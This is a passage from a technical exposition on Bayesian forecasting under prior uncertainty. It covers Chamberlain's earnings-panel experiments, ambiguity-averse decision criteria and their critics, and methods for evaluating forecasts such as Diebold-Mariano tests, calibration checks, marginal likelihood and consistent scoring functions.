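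The variance ratio λ determines how much the forecaster relies on a worker's own record. Given the other parameters, the estimate of a worker's effect puts a weight of Tλ/(1 + Tλ) on that worker's T years of data and the rest on the common distribution. With two years of data, the weight is 17% if λ is 0.1, 67% if it is 1 and 98% if it is 25.

The uniform prior can be useful even if nobody believes it. Chamberlain relies on an argument that Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Savage called stable estimation in 1963. If someone's prior changes only gently over the range of values that fit the data well, and does not strongly favour values elsewhere, replacing it with a uniform one barely changes the posterior. The argument can fail at special points such as λ = 0. A uniform density gives zero probability to that exact value, so someone who thinks workers might not differ at all has to add a lump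 of probability there.

### Why admissibility is not enough

Under Wald's complete class theorem, every admissible rule is a Bayes decision rule for some prior, or for a sequence of priors. This alone does not justify using a particular prior without checking it.

In the budget example, "opposite of last year" is inadmissible because repeating last year's figure has a lower risk in both states. The other three rules are all Bayes rules, each for a different range of prior probabilities. A forecaster who considers only Bayes rules therefore overlooks no better rule, but the theorem does not show which of the three to choose.

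The earnings model is a more serious example. Suppose a forecaster skips the first stage and gives each worker's effect its own uniform prior. The posterior mean of γ is then the fixed-effects estimator, which econometricians usually calculate by least squares with a separate constant for each worker. It is a Bayes estimator, and a version with a proper prior, uniform over a very wide but finite range, is admissible. However, if the number of years stays fixed, the fixed-effects estimator does not approach the true γ as the number of workers grows.

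Independent uniform priors on the effects of a hundred workers amount to near certainty that workers differ enormously, which corresponds to an infinite λ, even though a uniform prior on one effect looks cautious. Chamberlain tried adding to S a process with λ between 1,000 and 1,001, where this prior should do well. With 100 workers and two years, the average error in estimating γ was about 0.004 for the fixed-effects estimator, the nested-prior estimator and the best possible estimator, so even there the fixed-effects estimator could gain almost nothing over the nested-prior one.

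### The earnings experiment

Chamberlain tested the priors on 15 data-generating processes based on the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a survey that has followed American families since 1968. The processes combine three average values of γ (0.2, 0.5 and 0.8) with five ranges for λ (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.3, 0.3 to 1, 1 to 5 and 5 to 25). Within each process, the parameters vary from sample to sample. The standard deviation of γ is 0.22, and σ is between 0.24 and 0.43 in 80% of cases.

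He drew 5,000 samples from each process and calculated each procedure's average loss. He then subtracted the average loss of someone who knew the process but not the parameter values behind a particular sample. The difference is the regret, and he reported each procedure's largest regret over the 15 processes.

The uniform prior did badly at estimating γ when λ was close to zero, so Chamberlain added a second, point-mass prior. It gives λ = 0 a probability of 10% and spreads the other 90% over a gamma distribution with a mean of 12.5. The table shows the largest regret in estimating γ under absolute error loss.

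| Workers | Years | Uniform prior | Point-mass prior | Fixed effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 4 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.64 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.004 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.13 |

The fixed-effects estimator had a higher risk than the uniform nested prior in all 15 processes, and having ten times as many workers did not improve it. With 100 workers and two years, a regret of 0.11 is large for a parameter that typically lies between 0 and 1. In one process with λ below 0.1, the true γ was below its posterior median in only 12% of samples instead of 50%, so the estimate was usually too low. The point-mass prior raised that figure to 43%. It also reduced the largest regret among the processes with λ below 0.1 from 0.11 to 0.04. It did worse elsewhere, though, and its overall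 maximum regret was only slightly lower.

Chamberlain also tried a shortcut that fixed λ at its most probable value. Its regrets for the 0.05 and 0.95 quantiles of γ were 0.27 and 0.71, compared with 0.21 and 0.36 for the uniform prior, which averages over λ. This is the same plug-in problem as before, and it is again worst in the tails.

The results differ when the aim is to forecast a worker's earnings. The next table again uses 100 workers and two years, and its quantile forecasts minimise a linear loss with a ratio of 19 to 1.

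| Forecast of log earnings | Largest regret, uniform prior | Largest regret, point-mass prior |
|---|---|---|
| One year ahead, median | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| Ten years ahead, median | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Ten years ahead, 0.05 quantile | 0.49 | 1.4 |
| Ten years ahead, 0.95 quantile | 0.47 | 1.1 |

In the process where the uniform prior did worst, even someone who knew the process would make an average error of about 0.26 one year ahead, or roughly 25% to 30% in earnings. The uniform prior added 0.004, or 1.5% of that unavoidable error, so a better prior would barely improve these forecasts. For the 0.05 and 0.95 quantiles one year ahead, the uniform prior's largest regret was 0.01 on a risk of about 0.7.

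A prior can be poor for estimating γ but harmless for forecasting next year's earnings, as two hypothetical populations of workers show. In the first, γ is 0.5 and workers do not differ permanently. In the second, γ is 0 and permanent differences account for half the variance of log earnings. In both, the correlation between earnings in successive years is 0.5. If we know only that a worker earned 0.4 log points above average this year, the best forecast for next year is 0.2 above average in either population, so a prior that favours the wrong one does no harm. Ten years ahead, the best forecast is almost exactly average in the first population but still 0.2 above average in the second.

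Chamberlain (2000), in *Econometric Applications of Maxmin Expected Utility*, describes this difficulty in the same model. Data on many workers can give a precise estimate of the covariance between successive years, but many pairs of γ and λ imply the same covariance, because a lower γ can offset a higher λ.

At ten years, the errors in γ therefore matter, and neither prior is reliable. The uniform prior's regret adds 0.09 to an unavoidable error of 0.71. For the 0.05 quantile, its regret is 0.49, about a quarter of the unavoidable risk of 2.0. The point-mass prior's regret is lower in the same process, at 0.28, but reaches 1.4 in another. At this horizon, the point-mass prior did better than the uniform prior only when λ was below 0.1, and Chamberlain concluded that he could not generally recommend it. Its large tail errors may arise because permanent differences are sometimes mistaken for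 persistence under this prior, and deviations compound when γ is above 1. At γ = 1.1, a deviation grows 2.6-fold in ten years.

The ranking of two priors thus depends on the horizon and the loss as well as on the data. Under the minimax criterion, the point-mass prior is narrowly better for estimating γ with 100 workers and two years of data, but the uniform prior is better for the ten-year forecasts. The one-year result is therefore little reassurance to someone deciding how much to save for a bad decade. With four years of data instead of two, though, the uniform prior's regret for the 0.05 quantile falls from 0.49 to 0.09.

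All 15 processes share the model's equation and normal errors, so the experiment tests the prior but not the model. Chamberlain noted that S need not be tied to one parametric model. He left for later a test in which the worker chooses how much to consume and save.

Newer work uses empirical Bayes, which estimates the first stage of the prior from the data instead of giving it a second stage. *Large-Scale Estimation under Unknown Heteroskedasticity* (2025) finds that such estimators have expected loss close to that of a rule that uses the true distribution of individual effects, and extends the method to forecasts for many short series. *Empirical Bayes Estimation in Heterogeneous Coefficient Panel Models* (2026), which also lets persistence differ between individuals, proves that the average squared gap between its forecasts and the ideal ones shrinks to zero as the number of individuals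 grows. These are large-sample guarantees, so someone with 100 workers still needs a simulation.

### Preparing for the worst prior

Minimax regret keeps the Bayesian method and uses S only to check the result. Economists have also proposed criteria that account for doubt about the prior when making the decision, and Chamberlain compared three of them in his 2020 review.

The usual motivation for these criteria is an example Daniel Ellsberg gave in 1961. An urn contains 30 balls of colour A and 60 balls that are either B or C, in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on A than on B, but would rather bet on "B or C" than on "A or C". No single assignment of probabilities justifies both choices, since the first requires A to be more probable than B and the second requires the opposite. People who choose this way seem to dislike unknown odds, which economists call ambiguity aversion.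 Chamberlain thought such choices were a mistake, but he was interested in the criteria because they might make a decision less sensitive to a doubtful prior.

#### Maxmin expected utility

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed the maxmin expected utility criterion in 1989. The decision maker finds each rule's lowest expected utility over a set of priors and picks the rule for which this is highest. In terms of losses, the criterion minimises the largest expected loss over the set. The chosen rule is generally a Bayes rule for the least favourable prior, the one in the set under which the smallest achievable expected loss is largest.

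For the budget office, the least favourable prior probability of a strong economy is 0.2. The rule based on this prior forecasts 3.33% after a good year and 0% after a bad one, and has a risk of 1.60 in both states. But if the probability of a strong economy is 0.9, the rule's regret is 0.60, twice the minimax bound. The rule protects against the situation in which forecasting is hardest, where much of the loss is unavoidable.

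Using the least favourable prior can lead to absurd forecasts. Chamberlain (2001), in *Minimax Estimation and Forecasting in a Stationary Autoregression Model*, considered a series with a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and an unknown persistence between 0 and 1. The series is hardest to forecast when persistence is 0, so the least favourable prior puts all its probability there, and the maxmin forecast is 0 whatever the data. If persistence is 0.9, the root mean squared error of this forecast one period ahead is 1.00, compared with 0.44 for someone who knew the persistence. Forecasting with a maximum likelihood estimate of persistence from 16 observations gives a root mean squared error of at most 1.019, so the maxmin forecaster ignores the data to avoid an increase of at most 2%.

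To fix this, Chamberlain allowed only reasonable priors in the set, a condition that the statistician I. J. Good had proposed in 1952. Chamberlain replaced the single points with six spread-out distributions for persistence. In a version of the problem that fixes the variance of the shocks instead, the criterion still selected one of the six for forecasts five and ten periods ahead. He found this acceptable to the extent that each of the six was a reasonable belief.

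Others have switched to regret for the same reason. *Learning Against Nature* (2026) studies a problem where someone learns from signals of unknown quality. It rejects the maxmin criterion as trivial there, because maxmin does not reward using data that might have been informative. A decision maker who uses minimax regret does learn, but concludes too little from large samples and still has some regret with infinite data.

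#### Multiplier preferences

Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent brought this criterion into economics from engineering. The forecaster starts from a reference distribution q, such as the usual predictive distribution, and imagines an opponent who can replace it with any other distribution p at a price. The price is κR(p‖q), where R is relative entropy, a measure of how far p is from q. The forecaster's problem simplifies to choosing the x that minimises

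κ log E_q[exp(L(x, W)/κ)].

A very large κ gives ordinary expected loss, and a small one lets the opponent do more damage. After a good year, the budget office's reference probability of 4% growth is 0.664. With κ = 1 the office forecasts 2.34%, and with κ above about 5.9 it forecasts 4%, as it would under ordinary expected loss.

The formula also shows that the forecaster behaves exactly like a Bayesian who keeps the same prior but replaces the loss L with exp(L/κ), so an outsider could not tell concern about the prior from a stronger dislike of large errors. As with linex loss, if the predictive distribution is a Student t, the expected value of exp(L/κ) is infinite for every forecast, even when the original loss is linear.

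#### Smooth ambiguity

Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed a third criterion in 2005. The forecaster first averages the loss over outcomes for each parameter value, and then penalises variation in these averages across parameter values. With an exponential penalty, the forecast minimises

κ log E_θ[exp(L(θ, x)/κ)],

where L(θ, x) is the expected loss if θ is the true value. This is the same as applying multiplier preferences to the distribution of the parameters while trusting the rest of the model. With κ = 1 and posterior weights, the office forecasts 3.39% after a good year. It moves less far from 4% than under multiplier preferences because the penalty ignores the ordinary randomness of growth within each state.

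### What the critics say

The main objection to these criteria concerns timing. The table compares the rule the budget office would choose before seeing last year's growth with the forecast it would choose afterwards, with the same criterion but updated beliefs. The prior probability of a strong economy can be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9 under minimax regret and maxmin, and is one half under the other criteria.

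| Criterion | Planned after 4% | Planned after 0% | Chosen after 4% | Chosen after 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss, one prior | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Minimax regret | 4 | 0.25 | 3.06 | 1.86 |
| Maxmin | 3.33 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Multiplier, κ = 1 | 2.34 | 1.82 | 2.34 | 1.82 |
| Smooth ambiguity, κ = 1 | 4 | 0 | 3.39 | 1.15 |

Only expected loss and multiplier preferences lead an office to make the forecasts it planned before seeing the data. The maxmin office plans to respond to the data, but after seeing them it forecasts 2% whatever they show. After either kind of year, its updated beliefs about the chance of 4% growth range from below one half to above it, and a forecast of 2% has an expected loss of 2 under all of them.

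Lim concludes that decision makers should apply a minimax criterion after seeing the data only if the priors in the set differ in ways the data cannot reveal. The office's priors do not meet this condition, because a good year is much more probable under a prior of 0.9 than under a prior of 0.1.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) argue in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* that people who choose as in Ellsberg's example must also accept choices that most economists consider absurd, such as taking irrelevant sunk costs into account or avoiding free information. The urn illustrates the second. Suppose a maxmin decision maker thinks that B's probability is between 1/6 and 1/2. A bet on "B or C" wins with probability 2/3, and a bet on "A or C" wins with a probability of at least 1/2, so he prefers "B or C". Now somebody offers to tell him whether the ball is C before he chooses between A and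 B. If it is not C, the probability of A is at least 0.40 and that of B at least 0.33, so he picks A. This leaves him with "A or C", which lowers his guaranteed chance of winning from 2/3 to 1/2, so if he foresees this, he will pay not to be told.

Defenders can cite a 2007 result by Eran Hanany and Klibanoff, who showed that an ambiguity-averse person can stick to the original plan if the way he updates his beliefs depends on that plan. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that beliefs should change only in response to facts. Nehring, commenting on their paper, asks whether the models are meant mainly to describe behaviour or to guide it. The question is decisive for a forecaster, because a model that only describes people's dislike of ambiguity gives no reason to build that dislike into a budget forecast.

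In *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty* (2001), Sims also criticised applications of the minimax approach to monetary policy. They protected policymakers against small errors in a model's coefficients while taking for granted much more doubtful things, such as whether inflation affects output in the long run. He thought that talk of robustness could distract people from these larger uncertainties. He also warned that a maxmin decision maker facing a sequence of choices can accept a series of bets that is certain to lose money. Sims still thought the method could help decision makers find priors they had not considered and might on reflection find reasonable.

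Chamberlain eventually took a similar position. His 2020 review recommends choosing by expected utility and then using multiplier preferences as a sensitivity analysis, with κ set so that the least favourable distribution remains plausible. For the budget office, κ = 1 lowers the probability of 4% growth after a good year from 0.664 to 0.50, the same probability that a prior of 0.2 on a strong economy would give. If the office finds 0.2 credible, it should think harder about its prior before forecasting 4%; otherwise it can keep its forecast.

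Chamberlain wanted the analysis to vary the whole predictive distribution, because varying only the prior creates the inconsistency in the last row of the table. In *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification*, Hansen and Sargent prefer to keep doubts about the prior separate from doubts about the model, and in 2023 they proposed criteria with a separate penalty for each. A client can then see which doubt is driving the forecast, but someone has to set more parameters.

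### Recent applications

The practical obstacle to using minimax regret is often computation, and exact rules are available for only a few problems. *On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play* (2025) quotes Manski's judgement that "the primary challenge to use of statistical decision theory is computational". It approximates a minimax regret rule through a repeated game in which the decision maker and an opponent who picks the data-generating process each respond to the other's past choices.

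Two papers from 2026 apply these criteria to combining forecasts from several experts when the decision maker does not know the prior behind them. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* finds a rule whose largest regret is 0.0255, compared with 0.0303 for the best earlier rule and 0.0311 for a rule that uses the average of the two forecasts as the prior. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* uses the maxmin criterion and assumes only that each expert's stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. In its worked example, the robust decision maker earns about 1.4% less than one who knows the prior. That is a small loss for not having to specify a prior, but it could be larger in other problems.

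Forecasters have also tried robust methods on Iowa's revenue, as discussed below. When Chamberlain wrote his review, most applied work on the portfolio problem he started from still used a single prior, and he thought that ideas from the ambiguity literature could be fruitful there. *Robust Bayesian Portfolio Optimization with Discrepancy-based Posterior Ambiguity* (2026) applies such ideas to an investor who trades continuously. The investor updates beliefs in the usual Bayesian way and then guards against every distribution within a given distance of the posterior. This set of distributions can change as data arrive, and the investor can impose several distance limits at once.

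## Judging the forecasts by how they perform

Economists usually judge a forecasting method by its average loss over a run of past forecasts, which is a frequentist standard. The Bayesian method instead conditions on the data the forecaster has seen. The two standards can lead to different conclusions about which model is better and whether a forecaster has done a good job.

### The likelihood principle

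The Bayesian position follows from the likelihood principle, under which the likelihood contains all the information the data provide about the unknowns. Two results whose likelihoods differ only by a constant factor should therefore lead to the same conclusions.

Suppose a forecaster claims that revenue falls short of her forecasts half the time. One auditor examines the last 12 years and finds three shortfalls. Another works backwards through the same records until he has found three shortfalls, and stops at the twelfth year. If p is the true probability of a shortfall, both likelihoods are proportional to p³(1 − p)⁹, so a Bayesian with a given prior for p reaches the same posterior from either audit.

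A frequentist test calculates how often a result at least this extreme would occur if the claim were true. That probability is 7.3% for the first auditor (three or fewer shortfalls in 12 years) and 3.3% for the second (12 or more years to find three shortfalls). At the usual 5% threshold, only the second auditor rejects the claim, although both have read the same records. Frequentists reply that an auditor who decides when to stop can stop at a convenient moment, so a measure of reliability ought to depend on the stopping rule.

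The principle also conflicts with a common way of choosing a forecasting model. Someone who needs forecasts two years ahead will often compare models by their two-year-ahead errors. But a model's two-year-ahead density is

p(yₜ₊₂ | Yₜ) = ∫ p(yₜ₊₂ | yₜ₊₁, Yₜ) p(yₜ₊₁ | Yₜ) dyₜ₊₁,

and the integral runs over every value that year t + 1 could have taken, including all those it did not take. The comparison therefore depends partly on what each model would have predicted after events that never happened.

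In a simple example, growth is always either 4% or 0%. In model A the probability of 4% is 0.8 every year. In model B it is 0.8 after a good year but only 0.1 after a bad one. If every year on record has been good, both models gave each observation a probability of 0.8, so they have the same likelihood. Two years ahead, model A still gives 4% a probability of 0.8, but model B gives it 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.66. Their mean forecasts are 3.2% and 2.64%, so model A has the smaller two-year-ahead error every time, even though the models differ only in what they predict after a bad year and the record contains no bad years.

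A forecaster who believes neither model may still want to compare them at the horizon that matters, since a wrong model can do well one year ahead and badly two years ahead. This is a reasonable defence of comparing them at that horizon, but it means giving up the Bayesian comparison's assumption that one of the models is right.

### Average loss and tests of equal accuracy

To build a record, the forecaster usually runs a pseudo-real-time experiment. The first R observations serve to estimate the model, which then forecasts the next observation. The forecaster re-estimates the model with one more observation, forecasts again, and continues until there are P forecasts. The estimation sample can grow each time (a recursive scheme) or keep a fixed length by dropping the oldest observation (a rolling scheme), which gives some protection if the parameters drift. The average loss is

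L̄ = (1/P) Σ L(xₜ, yₜ),

where xₜ is the forecast of yₜ.

The forecasts have to be out of sample because a model fits the data it was estimated on too well. For a linear regression with k coefficients, T observations and a disturbance variance of σ², Elliott and Timmermann show that the average squared error is σ²(1 − k/T) within the sample and approximately σ²(1 + k/T) on new data. For the first Iowa model, with about 30 quarters and eight coefficients per equation, the formulas suggest average squared errors about 27% below σ² in the sample and 27% above it afterwards, though they are only a rough guide with so few observations. Adding coefficients always lowers the error within the sample but can easily raise the error on new data.

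Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed the standard test of whether two methods are equally accurate in 1995. For each period, compute the difference in loss, dₜ = L(x₁ₜ, yₜ) − L(x₂ₜ, yₜ). If the methods have the same expected loss, dₜ averages zero, and the statistic

DM = d̄ / √(V̂/P)

has approximately a standard normal distribution. Here d̄ is the average difference and V̂ estimates its long-run variance. Hansen and Timmermann (2015) point out that this is essentially a robust t-statistic, and credit its success to its simplicity and to the wide range of loss functions it accepts.

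Forecasts more than one period ahead have overlapping errors, so V̂ must account for the correlation between them. For example, an unexpected recession in the spring spoils forecasts made in both the autumn and the winter. For forecasts h periods ahead, V̂ is the variance of dₜ plus twice the sum of its autocovariances at lags 1 to h − 1. With 40 forecasts, an average difference of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 1.5, DM is 1.26 for one-quarter-ahead forecasts. If the forecasts are two quarters ahead and successive differences have a correlation of 0.4, DM falls to 0.94. Both values are well below 1.96, the threshold for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and ten years of quarterly forecasts are often too few to distinguish between two sensible methods.

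#### Estimated parameters and nested models

Diebold and Mariano's calculation takes the forecasts as given. When the forecasts come from a model, errors in the estimated parameters add further noise. Kenneth West showed in 1996 how to account for this noise. The usual critical values remain appropriate if the number of forecasts is small relative to the number of observations used for estimation.

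Comparing two models is harder when one contains the other. Economists often ask, for example, whether adding income to a model that predicts revenue from its own past improves the forecasts. If income is useless, the larger model has the same population forecast as the smaller one, but it has to estimate coefficients whose true values are zero. The noise in those estimates should make its errors larger than the smaller model's, even when the hypothesis of equal accuracy is true.

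Clark and West (2005), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, correct for this. Let e₁ₜ be the error of the small model and e₂ₜ the error of the large one. Since e₂ₜ = e₁ₜ + x₁ₜ − x₂ₜ,

e₁ₜ² − e₂ₜ² = −2e₁ₜ(x₁ₜ − x₂ₜ) − (x₁ₜ − x₂ₜ)².

If the additional variables are useless, the first term on the right should average about zero. The second term is never positive, and it is what makes the large model look bad. Clark and West add it back and test whether the average of

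fₜ = e₁ₜ² − [e₂ₜ² − (x₁ₜ − x₂ₜ)²]

is above zero, rejecting at the 5% level if its t-statistic exceeds 1.645. Suppose that the mean squared error is 4.0 for the small model and 4.3 for the large one, and that the squared gap between their forecasts averages 0.5. The raw comparison favours the small model by 0.3, and the adjusted one favours the large model by 0.2.

In 48 sets of simulations with useless additional variables, a test at the 10% level should have rejected equal accuracy about 10% of the time. The median rejection rate was below 1% without the correction and about 8% with it. A later paper, *Equivalence Between Out-of-Sample Forecast Comparisons and Wald Statistics*, simplifies the theory by connecting these tests to Wald statistics, which are ordinarily used to test whether coefficients are zero. It also gives a simple form for the tests' distribution when the models are nested.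 In *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models*, Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht (2024) deal with models that may or may not make the same forecasts. They add a small random disturbance to both the numerator and the denominator of the Diebold-Mariano statistic, because both can shrink to zero in this case.

Rejection in Clark and West's test is evidence that the coefficients on income are not all zero in the population, but a budget office wants to know which model will forecast better with the data it has. By Elliott and Timmermann's formula, an additional predictor improves the forecasts only if it lowers the disturbance variance by more than about one part in T, or about 3% with 30 quarters. So even if income helps to predict revenue and the test correctly detects this, the office could still forecast better by leaving income out.

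### Calibration

Average loss ranks point forecasts. A forecaster who publishes a whole distribution also needs to check whether its probabilities match what happens, and can do so with the probability integral transform. For each period, this is the predictive probability of an outcome at or below the one that occurred, uₜ = Fₜ(yₜ). If the predictive distribution is normal with mean 3 and standard deviation 1.5, growth of 1.99% gives u = 0.25.

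If the forecast distributions are right, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The probability that u is at most v is the probability that y is at most the v quantile, which is v by definition. For one-step-ahead forecasts that make full use of the past, the values of u are also independent. A forecaster can check whether the values are uniform with a histogram or a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the observed and the uniform distribution. To check independence, the forecaster can look at correlations between successive values and between their squared distances from ½.

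Too many values of u near 0 and 1 mean that the distributions are too narrow, and too many near 0 alone mean that they are too optimistic. Suppose the forecaster reports a standard deviation of 1.5 when the true figure is 2. Outcomes will fall below the stated 0.10 quantile in 17% of years, which is a serious matter for a cautious client. But the largest gap between the true distribution of u and the uniform one is only 0.07, and with 40 forecasts the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test rejects at the 5% level only when the observed gap exceeds about 0.21, so passing the test with a short record is weak evidence that the tails are right.

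Testing whether successive values of u are independent detects a fault that the uniformity test misses. Suppose growth has a long-run mean of 3%, a standard deviation of 2 points and a correlation of 0.6 between successive years. A forecaster who reports the same long-run distribution every year will have perfectly uniform values of u, but successive values will have a correlation of about 0.58. A forecaster who ignores useful information can still pass both tests if the omission does not make the values of u dependent across years. Calibration is therefore a minimum requirement, and it does not show which of two calibrated forecasters is better informed. For forecasts h periods ahead, values of u up to h − 1 periods apart are correlated even when the forecasts are perfect. Estimated parameters complicate the critical values here too.

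### The marginal likelihood as a record of forecasts

Bayesians compare models with the marginal likelihood, the probability that a model and its prior together gave to the observed data. It seems at first to measure how well a model fits the past, but it is really a score for a sequence of forecasts. By the definition of conditional probability, and then by averaging over the parameters,

p(Y_T) = p(y₁) × p(y₂ | Y₁) × … × p(y_T | Y_T₋₁),

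p(yₜ | Yₜ₋₁) = ∫ p(yₜ | Yₜ₋₁, θ) p(θ | Yₜ₋₁) dθ.

Each factor is the predictive density for period t, calculated with the posterior from the data up to period t − 1 and evaluated at the value observed in period t. Each density uses only earlier data, so a model with too many coefficients does not score higher by fitting noise.

Suppose the budget office from earlier, whose model gives a strong and a weak state equal prior probability, sees growth of 4%, 4% and then 0%. The model gave these outcomes probabilities of 0.55, 0.664 and 0.262, each calculated before the year began, and their product is 0.0955. Averaging the probability of the whole sequence over the two states gives the same figure, ½(0.8² × 0.2) + ½(0.3² × 0.7). A rival model that gives 4% and 0% growth equal probability each year assigns the sequence a probability of 0.5³, or 0.125. The Bayes factor is the ratio of the two, 0.0955/0.125,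 or 0.76. Multiplying it by the prior odds gives the posterior odds, so an office that started with even odds now gives its own model a probability of 43%.

Geweke (1994), in *Bayesian Comparison of Econometric Models*, uses the separate factors for diagnosis. An unusually low factor marks an observation to which the model gave a low probability given the earlier data, and comparing two models' factors shows which observations decided between them. In this example, the two-state model was ahead after two good years, with 0.365 against 0.25, but fell behind in the final year because its forecast had become too confident.

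The log predictive score is the sum of log p(yₜ | Yₜ₋₁) over the record. Over the full sample it equals the log of the marginal likelihood, because the marginal likelihood is the product of these predictive densities. The score can also compare non-Bayesian forecasts. Geweke and Amisano (2009), in *Optimal Prediction Pools*, define a prediction model as any statement of a probability distribution for an outcome not yet observed, and a panel of experts could supply one.

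#### Why the prior matters so much

The prior affects the marginal likelihood far more than it affects the forecasts. In the earlier example, growth averaged 3% over five years, with a known standard deviation of 2 points. The first model fixes the long-run average at 2%, and the second gives it a normal prior centred on 2%. The table shows the effect of widening that prior. The last column assumes that growth in the first year was also 3%. Both Bayes factors compare the second model with the first, so a figure below 1 favours the fixed average.

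| Prior standard deviation | Forecast for next year | Predictive standard deviation | Bayes factor, all five years | Bayes factor, years 2 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.56 | 2.11 | 0.94 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 2.99 | 2.19 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 3.00 | 2.19 | 0.017 | 0.74 |

Raising the prior standard deviation from 10 to 100 barely changes the forecast but cuts the Bayes factor to a tenth. Nearly all of that drop comes from the first year. Under a prior with a standard deviation of 100, average growth of 80% is quite plausible, so the first prediction covers a very wide range and gives any particular outcome a low density. One observation is enough to locate the average roughly, so the later factors are nearly the same under both priors.

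As the prior widens without limit, the posterior converges but the marginal likelihood goes to zero, which statisticians call Lindley's paradox. A completely flat prior, such as the one the Iowa institute used for its coefficients, can therefore produce good forecasts but no meaningful marginal likelihood.

Geweke's answer is to treat an early part of the sample as part of the prior. The forecaster updates the original prior, which may be flat, with the first observations, and compares models only on how well they predict the rest. The last column of the table uses a single year this way. Geweke also made the proposal because economists normally look at all their data while deciding which models to consider, so a comparison on the same data is biased even if nobody intends it. He concluded that models can be compared fairly only on observations from after they were built. He left open how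 much the original prior still matters, but expected its effect to be small once the early sample is long enough.

### When the evaluation uses a different loss

All of these tools assume that the evaluator and the forecaster use the same loss function. Suppose the earlier normal predictive distribution for revenue growth, with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.5, is exactly right. For a client who weights shortfalls three times as heavily as surpluses, the best forecast is the 0.25 quantile, 1.99. The table compares it with the mean.

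| | Forecast of 1.99 | Forecast of 3.00 |
|---|---|---|
| Average error (outcome minus forecast) | 1.01 | 0 |
| Mean squared error | 3.27 | 2.25 |
| Mean absolute error | 1.46 | 1.20 |
| Expected loss for this client | 1.91 | 2.39 |

On the three conventional measures the forecast of 1.99 is clearly worse, although it costs the client 20% less. If each year's forecast has the same form, an ordinary test for bias will typically show that the forecasts are biased within about ten years. A Diebold-Mariano test on squared errors will typically show that they are significantly worse than the mean after about 34 years, while the same test on the client's own loss will typically take about 51 years to show that they are significantly better. The right way to check this forecaster is to count shortfalls, which should occur in a quarter of years.

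Gneiting shows in a simulation how badly a mismatch can distort a ranking. Three forecasters predict a volatile asset price one day ahead for 100,000 days. The statistician knows the process that generates the price and always reports the true conditional mean. The optimist always forecasts 5 and the pessimist always forecasts 0.05. The table gives their average scores; lower is better. Percentage error divides the error by the outcome, and relative error divides it by the forecast.

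| | Squared error | Absolute error | Absolute percentage error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |
| "Mr. Bayes" | 5.07 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The pessimist beats the statistician on absolute error and percentage error, and the optimist beats her on relative error. Mr. Bayes knows what the statistician knows, but he also knows how he will be scored, and each time he reports the number with the lowest expected loss. He comes first or ties for first on every measure. Under percentage error his best forecast is practically zero, because any larger forecast has a very large percentage error when the outcome is tiny. Gneiting cites a 2007 survey in which 44% of the responding businesses used percentage error.

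The remedy is a scoring function that is consistent for the summary the forecaster has to report. A scoring function S is consistent for a summary t, such as the mean, if

E[S(t, Y)] ≤ E[S(x, Y)]

for every forecast x and every distribution under consideration, so that nobody can improve their expected score by reporting something else. The functions consistent for the mean are those built from a convex function φ, described above. Those consistent for the α quantile have the form

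S(x, y) = (1{x ≥ y} − α)(g(x) − g(y)),

where g never decreases and 1{x ≥ y} is 1 if the forecast is at least as high as the outcome and 0 otherwise. With g(x) = x and α = 0.25, this is the 3-to-1 linear loss divided by four. Some summaries have no consistent scoring function. One is conditional value-at-risk, the average outcome in a stated worst share of cases. An official who asks forecasters for average revenue growth in the worst tenth of years cannot rank their answers by averaging any score of this kind.

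### Rankings that change with the loss

There are still infinitely many consistent functions to choose from. Patton (2014), in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, proves that the choice does not matter if one forecaster knows everything the other knows and more, both use correct models, and neither has to estimate any parameters.

The reason is easiest to see for the mean. If a forecaster reports the correct mean given what they know, their expected loss is E[φ(Y)] − E[φ(X)], where X is the forecast. The better-informed forecaster's X varies more because it responds to more news, and the other forecaster's X is an average of it. This extra variation raises E[φ(X)] and so lowers the loss, whichever convex φ the evaluator uses.

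Patton shows that the ranking can change if any one of the conditions fails. In one example, the outcome goes up or down by 1 with equal probability, falls by a further 5 in a crisis that has a 5% chance, and also includes a standard normal disturbance. One forecaster knows in advance whether the ordinary move will be up or down, and the other knows whether there will be a crisis. Both report the correct mean given what they know. Applying three loss functions to his example gives these expected losses.

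| Loss function (all consistent for the mean) | Sees ups and downs | Sees crises |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 2.19 | 2.00 |
| φ(t) = eᵗ, more weight on errors at high forecasts | 1.22 | 1.47 |
| φ(t) = e⁻ᵗ, more weight on errors at low forecasts | 19.3 | 12.9 |

Of two forecasters, a budget office that fears recessions should hire the one who better predicts crises, but an office that mostly needs to plan for booms might hire the other. An office can't say which one forecasts the mean better until it chooses a loss function.

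Estimation error can also make the ranking of forecasts depend on the loss function. In a simulation based on US inflation, Patton compared a simple random walk with a correct model whose coefficients were estimated from 100 observations. The random walk had the lower squared error, but the correct model did better when the loss put enough weight on extreme values.

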